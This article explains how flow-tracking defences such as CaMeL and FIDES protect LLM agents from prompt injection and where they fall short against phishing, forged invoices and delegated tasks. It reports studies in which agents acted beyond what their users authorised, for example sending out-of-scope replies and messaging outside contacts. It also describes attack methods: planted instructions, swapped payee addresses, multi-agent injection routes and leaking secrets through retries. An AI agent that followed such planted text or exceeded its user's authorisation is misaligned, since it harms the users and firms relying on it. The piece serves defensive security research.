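# What control-flow and data-flow defences of LLM agents do not stop: phishing and harmful user queries

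## How flow-based defences work and what they guarantee

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as ones that read mail or send money. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, and attackers can plant instructions in it that the agent sometimes follows. This attack is called prompt injection. Flow-based defences work against it from outside the model. They track where instructions and data come from and where data go, and they block any action that breaks a fixed policy. This section describes two such designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES.

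Such defences do much less about phishing, in which a message deceives its reader into acting, or about users who ask for something harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the invoices in an inbox, and one of them is forged. A defence that only tracks flow cannot tell the forged invoice from the real ones, so it can either block all the payments or let the forged one through with the rest.

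### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model only produces text, so an application around it has to carry out any actions. The usual arrangement is the agent loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The application sends the model a list of tools and the conversation so far, which begins with the developer's standing instructions and the user query (the user's instruction). The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the application runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

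The model receives the developer's instructions, the user query, and any content retrieved from the inbox or the web as a single stream of text. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces prompt injection to this mixture. The term comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of a database query before adding any outside input. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary language has no such grammar.

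Earlier defences tried to train models to ignore planted instructions, or to filter the instructions out beforehand. These methods make attacks less likely to succeed but don't guarantee an upper limit on the success rate. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to twelve published defences of this kind and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, which show that attackers succeeded in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% of the time with a hundred.

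### Control flow and data flow

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The agent has to find the notes, read the name and address, fetch the document and email it. The task's control flow is which tools the agent calls and in what order. Its data flow is which data reach which tool arguments, such as the address that goes from the notes into the email's recipient field.

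An attacker who can write in the notes can add a step, for example by planting an instruction to also forward the user's latest mail to an outside address. The attacker can instead leave the steps unchanged and replace only Bob's address. The agent then makes the same tool calls the user intended, but the document goes to the attacker.

In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits the agent's work between two models. A privileged model, which has tools, reads the user query and decides what to do. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and stores what it finds under labels such as "address-1". The privileged model passes these labels around without reading the text behind them, so text planted in the notes cannot add a step. The planted text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The CaMeL paper identified this flaw, which Willison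 says he had not known about.

### CaMeL: a program and an interpreter

CaMeL comes from a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. It keeps the two models and adds a check on data. The privileged model acts as a planner: it receives the user query and descriptions of the tools, and writes out the entire task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document the program would look roughly like this:

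```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes the program without seeing the notes. A purpose-built interpreter then runs it. When a line needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value, which never goes back to the planner.

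Every value carries tags. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "sources" tags, which record where a value came from, and "readers" tags, which record who may see it. The tags carry over to anything the program derives from the value, so the address inherits the tags of the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their tags and returns allow or deny. The policy for sending email might require the recipient to come from a trusted source. If outsiders can edit the notes, the call to send the document fails that test, and the system either stops or asks the user to approve.

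*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection against added steps control-flow integrity. It means that the agent can only follow paths in a plan that trusted information fixed in advance. Untrusted data may still select among those paths. For example, if the plan is to book a hotel only when its rating is above four, an untrusted rating can determine whether the agent books it.

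The data check blocks the attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's real address if that came from the same notes, because both would have the same source. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation.

### FIDES: labels on everything

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the model picks one step at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop, rather than following a program written in advance. Every message, tool result, argument and stored value has a label, and the system uses these labels to decide which steps to allow.

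An integrity label records whether untrusted parties could have written or influenced a piece of data. In the simplest version it has two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. The symbol ⊑ means "may flow to": trusted data may go where untrusted data are acceptable, but not the other way round. When data combine, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

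Data derived from any untrusted source is labelled untrusted. Confidentiality labels combine in a similar way, except that each label is a set of permitted readers and the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

The user query starts out labelled trusted and public. In a plain agent loop, once the agent reads an email from outside, the email becomes part of the conversation and everything the model produces afterwards counts as untrusted, because any part of the input may have shaped the output. FIDES avoids this by moving untrusted fields into named variables and showing the planner only the names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it needs a summary of the contents, it can call an isolated model that has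 no tools, and the answer goes into a new variable with the joined label. The planner can also read a variable directly, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.

Before each tool call, a policy engine applies two rules:

- **Consequential actions.** A consequential action is a tool call with effects that matter, such as a payment or a changed password. The agent may take one only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
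- **Permitted readers.** The agent may send data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is among the permitted readers of the data.

The rule about readers cannot stop planted text from triggering a message. It limits what the message may contain and who may receive it.

For their experiments, Costa and colleagues loosened both rules. The looser payment rule checked whether the decision to call the tool was trusted but ignored the labels of the arguments. An agent could therefore pay an account number copied from an untrusted file, as long as the decision to pay came from trusted text. The looser email rule allowed a message if its recipients were permitted to read its contents or if the agent had decided to send it in a trusted context. An attacker who replaced Bob's address with their own would therefore get the document, since the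 decision to send it came from the user. The rules as the paper first states them would block this. Much of the protection thus depends on the chosen policy, even when the underlying tracking is the same.

FIDES also allows endorsement, a deliberate exception in which a policy treats untrusted data as trusted for a given action. The system can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no, and a policy may then accept that answer in a consequential action even though it derives from untrusted text. The reasoning is that a single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction. The experiments did not use endorsement.

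### What explicit secrecy promises and omits

Costa and colleagues show that a labelled agent loop can protect against data leaks by enforcing a property called explicit secrecy. For any run of the agent, let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of that run's exact sequence of steps. If two starting states, *d*₁ and *d*₂, agree on everything public, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also agree on everything public, even if the secrets in *d*₁ and *d*₂ differ. This means that no step copies a secret, or anything computed from one, into a place where an attacker can read it.

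Explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed, so it permits leaks through the choice and order of tool calls. Suppose an agent sends a supplier an order only when the bank balance is high. The order doesn't contain the balance, but the supplier learns something about it from the order's arrival. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network traffic. It concerns only secrets, not whether the agent should have placed the order, which the rule about consequential actions partly addresses.

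Noninterference is a stricter property, which requires that nothing an outsider observes depends in any way on a secret. Costa and colleagues reject it as unworkable because it would in effect forbid the agent from using any tool with public effects once it had read something private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. Anyone who writes to it learns something private, as the user intended.

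CaMeL was published without a comparable theorem, and *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports leaks in it. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, the interpreter marks the variable as secret if it changes but leaves it public if it does not, so an observer can infer the secret from the unchanged value. Another leak comes from the loop that retries failed programs. Because this loop runs outside the interpreter, each blocked attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can keep the retries going can collect the whole secret. Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof that rules out such flaws. The proof guarantees a form of noninterference that still allows leaks through a program's failure to finish.

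### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks across a simulated office workspace, a bank, the chat service Slack and a travel service. The benchmark pairs each task with attackers' goals, such as a payment to the attacker's account, and plants instructions for achieving them in text that the agent reads during the task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal.

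In the 2025 FIDES tests, the AgentDojo benchmark counted 160 planted goals as carried out by an undefended agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues read through the runs and accepted 152 as real. With FIDES's policies on, AgentDojo still counted three, and they accepted none. Some corrections were made because AgentDojo can score an attack as successful once the agent requests a tool, even if the policy then blocks the call. Other dismissed cases broke no policy or only changed the wording of an answer. With the policy checks off, FIDES let 21 real attacks through, so tracking information flow is not enough without the policies.

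The zero is less surprising given how the data was labelled. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets it. The labels therefore match the attacks exactly. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a company labelling its own mail and files will have no list of attacks to work from.

Narisetty and colleagues report 2025 results for CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 model. It solved 77% of the tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, while processing nearly three times as much text. No attack within its threat model succeeded, although the evaluation recorded two successes. According to Garby and colleagues, one was a scoring error, in which the agent had only quoted hotel reviews. In the other, the agent followed a document's payment instructions, which the CaMeL paper treats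 as outside what the system is meant to stop.

The security result has held up on other models. *Twin Agent* (2026), which used CaMeL as a baseline for its own design, reports that CaMeL cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5% to 0.0%. The share of tasks completed also fell, from 61.9% to 30.9%, in a setup that allowed fewer retries than CaMeL's original design. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 37.5% of the user tasks.

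AgentDojo's attacks now succeed much less often against undefended agents. *ATrust* (2026) reports attack success rates without defences of 46.7% for GPT-4o and 8.3% for the newer Kimi-K2.5. On a version of the benchmark for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 0.0% for GPT-5.5, but they warn against taking the zero as general immunity. Their warning seems right, since *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a trial by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks.

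A fixed set of attacks is a weak test because real attackers adjust. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections based on which ones worked, and tested them against ten defences. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the rewritten ones through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Rewording an injection helps an attacker little against a check that doesn't depend on the wording, provided the policy is correct.

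These scores mostly concern control flow. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs tool calls or file reads that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Fixing the plan in advance generally defeats those attacks without any tracking of data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no data policies and still saw attack success at or near zero. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that strangers cannot add steps to the agent's work, but weaker evidence about whether these defences stop the swapped address.

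### What the guarantees take for granted

These defences assume that the user query is trusted. Costa and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe CaMeL's planner as working from a trusted query. Narisetty and colleagues note that the assumption fails if an attacker tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into the query, which makes the labels wrong from the start.

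It can also fail without any mistake by the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database and one to send messages, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent included both the summary and the planted instruction in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as the user query, so its planner read the instruction and added an email to an outsider. Each agent had kept its own control-flow integrity. In the wider tests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on average against CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without any defence, and every attack that got past CaMeL used this route. The rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers made agents pass untrusted text through a separate channel.

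An extra channel does not help when the user's own request is harmful. The planner turns the query into a plan, the data go where the user wants them, and the labels show no violation.

The policies also check only where data come from and where they are going, not whether they are true. A label records who could have written a piece of data, and a policy compares that with the data's destination. Costa and colleagues describe a task in which the agent checks a Paris hotel's reviews and books a room if its rating is above four. FIDES can hide the reviews from the planner and pass on only a yes or a no, which a policy may endorse. A fake review then cannot make the agent send money, but enough fake reviews can still turn the no into a yes, and the agent books the room even though every label is correct. Trusted data can also be wrong. A T label on Bob's address means that no untrusted party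 could have altered it, but Bob may have stopped using that account a year ago.

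## When the user asks the agent to act on an email

In a typical prompt injection, an email contains an instruction to do something the user never requested, such as make a payment when the user wanted only a summary of the inbox. Flow-based defences handle this well because they can compare the action with the user's query.

That comparison no longer helps with a delegating query, which is a user query that tells the agent to do what some outside text asks, such as "handle the requests in my inbox". The user hasn't said what the requests are and may not have read them. If a fraudster sent one of them, an agent that carries it out is still following the user's instruction. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* (Behuve, 2026), an account of CaMeL, warns that the system may be unable to reject phishing emails in this situation and leaves that responsibility with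 the user alone.

Users can't simply stop asking agents to act on emails. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that most instructions an agent finds in other people's content are harmless, and that many tasks depend on them, as when a checkout page asks the customer to log in first. Invoices are another example, since their purpose is to tell someone to pay a certain amount into a certain account.

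### Two invoices for £2,400

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells the agent to "pay the invoices that came in this week". One email contains a supplier's real invoice for £2,400. Another contains a copy of it with the same invoice number but a different bank account number.

CaMeL's planner can write the whole task as a program without seeing any mail, because the user has named the action. The program would look roughly like this:

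```
for email in emails_since("Monday"):
    if ask_quarantined("Is this an invoice?", email):
        bill = ask_quarantined("Account and amount", email)
        send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the loop once per email. Each time, the quarantined model returns yes and extracts the account number correctly. Nobody has tampered with the plan, and the interpreter reaches two payment calls that differ only in the account.

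FIDES gets to the same two calls one step at a time. The table follows both emails through it, with U for untrusted.

| Step | Real invoice | Forged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | Text goes into a variable, label U | Text goes into a variable, label U |
| Ask the isolated model whether it is an invoice | Yes, label U | Yes, label U |
| Extract the details | £2,400, supplier's account, label U | £2,400, forger's account, label U |
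| Request a tool call | `send_money` | `send_money` |
| Strict rule: the call and all its arguments must be trusted | Block | Block |
| Looser rule: only the decision to pay must be trusted | Allow | Allow |

The strict rule blocks both payments because the amounts and account numbers come from outside emails. The looser rule, which Costa and colleagues used for payments in their experiments, also blocks both unless someone adds to the policy an endorsement that accepts yes-or-no answers derived from untrusted text. The planner relies on such an answer to determine whether there is anything to pay, so without the endorsement its decision to pay is not fully trusted.

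FIDES blocked requests of this kind in its own evaluation. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file lowered the conversation's label, so FIDES refused to schedule the transaction or update the user's details. Costa and colleagues list these refusals among the intended failures.

### Why the policy must treat both emails alike

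The identical verdicts in the table do not depend on the details of FIDES. A policy of this type computes

verdict = *f*(tool, labels, matches)

where "matches" records how the arguments compare with any fixed lists the policy holds, such as a list of approved payees. The same inputs always give the same verdict. If the real invoice and the forged one produce the same tool, labels and matches, the policy must allow both or block both. The argument rests on these premises:

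- The agent requests the same tool for both emails.
- The policy decides from the tool, the labels and its lists, and does not interpret the emails.
- The contents of both emails carry the same labels.
- No list names the right account or otherwise separates the two.
- The policy judges each payment on its own, without regard to earlier ones.

The premise about labels is the easiest to dispute, because a system can use finer labels than trusted and untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe integrity labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and they note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses. Such labels might distinguish the real invoice from a forged one sent from another address, but not from one sent by a forger who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. The policy would also still need a list of the writers who may supply an account number, and someone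 would have to maintain it.

A policy could also take earlier payments into account. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily keep a record of past actions and check new ones against it. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would then block whichever payment the agent attempts second. If the agent reads the forged copy first, it pays the forger, and the rule blocks the payment to the supplier.

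Flow-based defences can therefore stop some phishing. The strict rule stops this fraud and keeps the £2,400 in the firm's account, but it also leaves the supplier unpaid and the user's task undone. That may well be the right choice for a large sum. However, the policy hasn't detected the fraud, since it would have blocked the payment even if the forged email had never arrived.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a related result that covers any way of deciding, including a model that reads every word. Let *O*(*w*) be everything the agent observes in a state of the world *w*, both the evidence it has verified and the claims it hasn't. Let π(*O*(*w*), *a*) be the probability that it then takes action *a*. Suppose *a* is appropriate in state *w*⁺ and inappropriate in state *w*⁻, where an attacker is at work, and suppose the agent observes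 the same thing in both. Then

π(*O*(*w*⁻), *a*) + [1 − π(*O*(*w*⁺), *a*)] = 1

The first term is the probability that the agent carries out the attack, and the bracket is the probability that it blocks the honest action. The agent sees the same observations in both states, so it acts with the same probability *p* in both, and the two error probabilities add up to *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. At least one of them is therefore one half or more. If the policy is deterministic, one of the errors is certain.

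This theorem goes further than the argument about labels, but it requires stronger conditions. The two emails in the example have different account numbers, so an agent that reads both might notice the conflict. The theorem applies to a harder case, in which only the email with the new account number arrives. Either the supplier has changed banks or a forger wrote the email, and an agent with no other information cannot do well in both situations. The argument about labels also covers more ordinary cases, because it only requires the emails' labels to match, even if every word differs.

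Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, and a trustworthy check on whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity.

### What could break the tie

The labels don't contain the information the system needs to tell the two invoices apart. The agent could get that information by reading the messages. Two invoices with the same number but different accounts would worry any bookkeeper, and a capable model could notice the discrepancy too.

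Once the planner has read the emails itself, the strict rule blocks the payment, however sound the planner's judgement was. The isolated model could instead read both emails and report whether each looks genuine, and the policy could endorse that answer. But a forger can get a yes without injecting any instruction, so the endorsed answer is only as reliable as the model's ability to spot a good forgery.

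The user may know things that neither email contains, such as whether the supplier has changed banks, and can phone to find out. According to Narisetty and colleagues, asking the user to endorse the action is the current way to handle tasks in which untrusted content must drive a consequential action. CaMeL and RTBAS, another flow-based defence, both do this. Narisetty and colleagues find it unsatisfactory because an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and people tire of frequent approval requests. They say the deepest open problem in the area is determining which of these tasks can be secured.

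Records about senders and payees could also show whether an invoice is genuine. If the firm has paid this supplier before, comparing the account number with the stored one reveals the forged copy without anyone reading it. A new supplier's first invoice has no stored number to check against. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue more generally that each means of verification covers only some of the claims an attacker can invent.

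### Instruction integrity

The forged invoice also poses a problem for definitions of a secure agent. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a property called instruction integrity, which requires that every action the agent takes be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user and not to injected content. Under this definition, when a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, for example by saying "follow this recipe", the actions that follow from that content are "authorized within the delegated scope".

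The clause is necessary because without it, an agent that set the oven to the recipe's temperature would violate the property. How it applies to the invoices depends on what the user delegated. If the user delegated paying whatever invoices arrived, the forged one is within scope, and instruction integrity holds even though the firm loses £2,400. If the user delegated paying only the firm's real suppliers, which seems closer to what the owner meant, the payment violates the property. But checking the property then requires knowing who wrote the email, which an untrusted label doesn't record.

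Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction integrity because it derives the sequence of tool calls from the trusted query alone. The rating is correct on the broad reading of the scope but not on the narrow one, because a loose payment policy would let CaMeL pay the forger.

They define three more properties. Data flow integrity restricts where data may go, tool integrity requires tools to do only what they declare, and judgment integrity requires that irrelevant material in untrusted text not change the agent's decisions. They argue that the four properties together protect every stage of the agent's work. The forged invoice casts doubt on that claim, because the payment sends no secret to the wrong place, the payment tool works as declared, and an account number is relevant to a payment. The number could still count as irrelevant under judgment integrity if the standard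 is an ideal reasoner who knows which invoice is genuine, but the agent has no access to that knowledge.

### Where the delegated scope ends

Few users spell out what they are delegating. Ma and colleagues sort user queries by how much each leaves to outside content. A fully specified query gives the action and all its details, such as a change of address that includes the new address. A "param-open" query gives the action but requires the agent to find some details elsewhere, as in paying the bill in a given file. An "action-open" query leaves even the action to outside content, as in doing all the tasks on an online to-do list.

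CaMeL's planner can handle the invoice query because it is param-open. With an action-open query, the planner doesn't know which tools the program should call, and it isn't allowed to read the text to find out. The Behuve account of CaMeL calls this the "data requires action" failure. AgentDojo hardly tests it. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require planning during the run.

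FIDES offers partial protection. Costa and colleagues describe an isolated model that reads an email and picks from a fixed menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding a message. Whoever writes the menu limits which actions an email can trigger. A planted request to change a password fails if that action isn't on the menu, but the policy can't distinguish a dishonest request to forward a message from an honest one.

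A limit on tools therefore settles only part of the question. "Pay the invoices" plainly doesn't authorise the agent to send out the customer list. It is less clear whether it covers a late fee, a deposit for an order the user doesn't remember, or an established supplier's new account. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes that untrusted content may guide the agent in the user's task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires someone to tell guidance from departure. The user said nothing about accounts, so a new account number doesn't depart from anything in the query.

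Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, run into this difficulty with a recipe website. The user asks the agent to order ingredients for dinner, and text on the site tells it to use a particular payment method. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's goal, because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formal definition gives a different result. Write *H* = 1 if an action serves the user's objective and *H* = 0 if it doesn't. Among other conditions, a secure action must satisfy

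*H* = 1 and (the instruction's source is authenticated or *H* = 1)

If the first part is true, so is the part in brackets. The test of the source therefore has no effect on the formula's result, and the website's choice of payment method passes.

The formula would treat the forged account number the same way, and the result would depend on *H*. Paying the forged invoice serves the objective if the objective is to pay the invoices that arrived, but not if it is to pay what the firm owes. Siu and colleagues present *H* as an ideal function that defenders can only approximate, for instance with another language model as judge. If the objective is to pay what the firm owes, the judge would have to identify the real invoice, which is the same problem the policy had.

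Attacks succeed more often when the user's query is vaguer. When Ma and colleagues attacked an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini with AgentDojo's standard injection, they succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on action-open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds. Rewritten injections got past the filter PIGuard 54.2% of the time on action-open tasks and 17.3% on fully specified ones. Ma and colleagues explain that once the user has left the choice of action to the agent, an injection can pass as ordinary data and no longer has to look like an instruction.

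Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which restrict what the agent may do, were exceptions. Attacks against them succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of task. For many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read data. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. If applied strictly to the invoices, that rule would reject the supplier's account as well as the forger's.

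Agents can misjudge the scope of a user's permission even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which the user lets someone direct a certain kind of action, without saying what is excluded, and that person later asks for something outside the permitted scope. With no earlier requests to go by, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the models had seen up to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. Examples evidently help a model work out what the user meant, and they helped Claude much more than the other two. However, a patient attacker who shapes the early requests can widen the scope before asking for anything harmful.

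### Phishing an agent and injecting it

Researchers distinguish phishing from prompt injection in different ways. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, use the email's content. Their phishing emails rely on deception and persuasion, and contain no text that tells the agent to override its instructions or that poses as a system message. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) uses authority instead. It defines indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in outside content, as instructions that influence the agent although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

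These definitions can classify the same email differently. A polite request for payment does not override any instructions, so Tan and colleagues would count it as phishing whatever the user had asked for. On the authority view, the classification depends on the query. If the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, no sender has authority to start a payment, and an email that causes one is an injection. If the user asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, the supplier has some authority over what the agent pays, and the forger falsely claims that authority. The authority view is more useful for understanding flow-based defences, because they check the action against the query, regardless of the email's tone.

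Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian have evidence that the text of an email isn't enough to determine whether it contains an injection. They made 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, barely distinguished the emails in each pair, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

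They also gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B under two kinds of user query. When the query authorised replies, the model replied more than 97% of the time, as it should. When the query authorised only reading, the model still replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't, so the claim made little difference. A plan fixed in advance from the read-only query would contain no step for sending mail, so CaMeL should prevent these replies. Under the query that authorises replies, the plan would contain that step whether the email was honest or dishonest.

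*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes agent phishing as a believable request, sent through a normal channel, that works because the agent acts before checking who asked. Varonis concedes that a request for someone's credentials is also an implicit instruction, so some cases are both phishing and injection. It separates the two by the defence they require. Defenders counter injection by controlling how the system handles instructions in data, and phishing by verifying the person making the request.

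In one of the company's tests, an email in a team lead's name, sent from an outside Gmail account, got an agent to hand over cloud keys and database passwords. A flow-based defence such as FIDES's rule about permitted readers could have helped here, because the passwords would carry a label listing who may see them, and the outside address would not be on it. The forged invoice is harder to stop because the forger wants money, not a secret. Paying it reveals nothing to the forger that wasn't already in the email, so a rule about readers would not block the payment.

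A single email can also combine phishing and injection. Suppose the forged invoice includes a request for the agent to save the new account as the supplier's default. The user asked only for payments, so CaMeL's program has no line that edits the payee records, and the request fails. But under a loose payment policy, the £2,400 still goes to the forger.

Agents without a fixed plan have to decide for themselves which requests in an email the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads. In each, a colleague asked for one thing the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one the user had not, such as confirming a commitment to an outside vendor. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outside contact in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and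 to zero for the other two.

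## What it costs to block or restrict delegated tasks

A designer could stop the forged invoice by never letting an agent act on untrusted text. This rule would not affect some tasks, but it would make others impossible because outside text determines what the agent should do. Costa and colleagues formally define these two kinds of task, which makes it possible to estimate how much work the rule would forbid.

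### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Let *D* be the set of states the user's data might be in when a task starts, such as all the possible contents of an inbox. For each state *d*, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task, where a sequence consists of tool calls and a final reply. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

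Otherwise it is data-dependent, and the agent has to learn something about the data before it can know what to do.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with three requests about the top three emails in an inbox. The simplest is to forward them to someone on Slack. The agent reads the emails into a variable and passes the variable to the messaging tool. It makes the same two calls whatever the emails contain, so the planner never needs to process them.

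If the user wants a summary sent instead, the task is still data-independent, but an isolated model has to read the emails and write the summary into a new variable. Text planted in the emails can spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, but it can't make the planner call a different tool.

Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email in their inbox requests a meeting. The agent should call the calendar only if it finds such a request, so the task is data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls is right for every inbox.

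### Ways to handle the meeting request

The planner could leave the emails hidden, but then it has no basis for deciding whether to create the event and should stop. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that never reads the contents of its variables, and no real attack succeeded against it. With GPT-4o, it completed 43% of AgentDojo's travel tasks, even though none of them can be solved just by passing variables around. They attribute such scores partly to gaps in the benchmark's scoring and partly to correct guesses, such as picking the right hotel without reading any reviews.

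The planner could instead read the emails to check whether anyone wants a meeting, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks any further consequential actions. An agent that reads everything completes far fewer tasks under such a policy. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent loop, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

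The planner could also learn only a yes or a no, which FIDES's policy can endorse:

1. The agent stores the three emails in a variable.
2. An isolated model checks whether any of them requests a meeting. The software restricts its output to true or false.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If the answer is true, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes this variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

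To support this, FIDES can add a value's type to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry, from a boolean (true or false) through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A boolean carries one bit, and a choice among *n* listed items carries at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for a menu of three actions. Whoever writes the emails can influence whether the planner creates an event, but can't make it send money, because that option isn't on the menu. The answers to *m* yes-or-no questions can select among up to 2^*m* paths, but the planner still determines what each path contains.

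The one-bit limit covers only the answer in step 3, and the date, time and participants in step 4 still come from the email. If an attacker sends a plausible meeting request, the isolated model correctly answers "true", and the attacker's email determines when the meeting takes place and who is invited. As with the invoice's account number, a policy that required these details to be trusted would also block the events the user wanted.

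Finally, the agent could ask the user to approve the calendar call or endorse the email. It could then still complete the task, but only if the user is available to answer.

### How much FIDES loses on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that about 20 of the 97 are data-dependent, spread very unevenly across environments. The table compares the share of these tasks in each environment with the tasks OpenAI's o1 model completed when not under attack.

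| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Completed, undefended | Completed, FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

A planner that solved every data-independent task and nothing else would score 56.2% in banking and 57.1% on Slack. FIDES came within three points of both figures, so the policy probably accounts for most of the loss there. The same planner would score 95% in the workspace and 90% in travel, far above what FIDES achieved. Most of the shortfall there must have other causes, such as the model's mistakes in handling variables. Better models should reduce those mistakes, since FIDES completed only 41% of the travel tasks with the weaker GPT-4o.

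Costa and colleagues left the yes-or-no route out of these results because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. Adding it would probably recover some of the lost banking tasks, but would also let outside text influence more actions.

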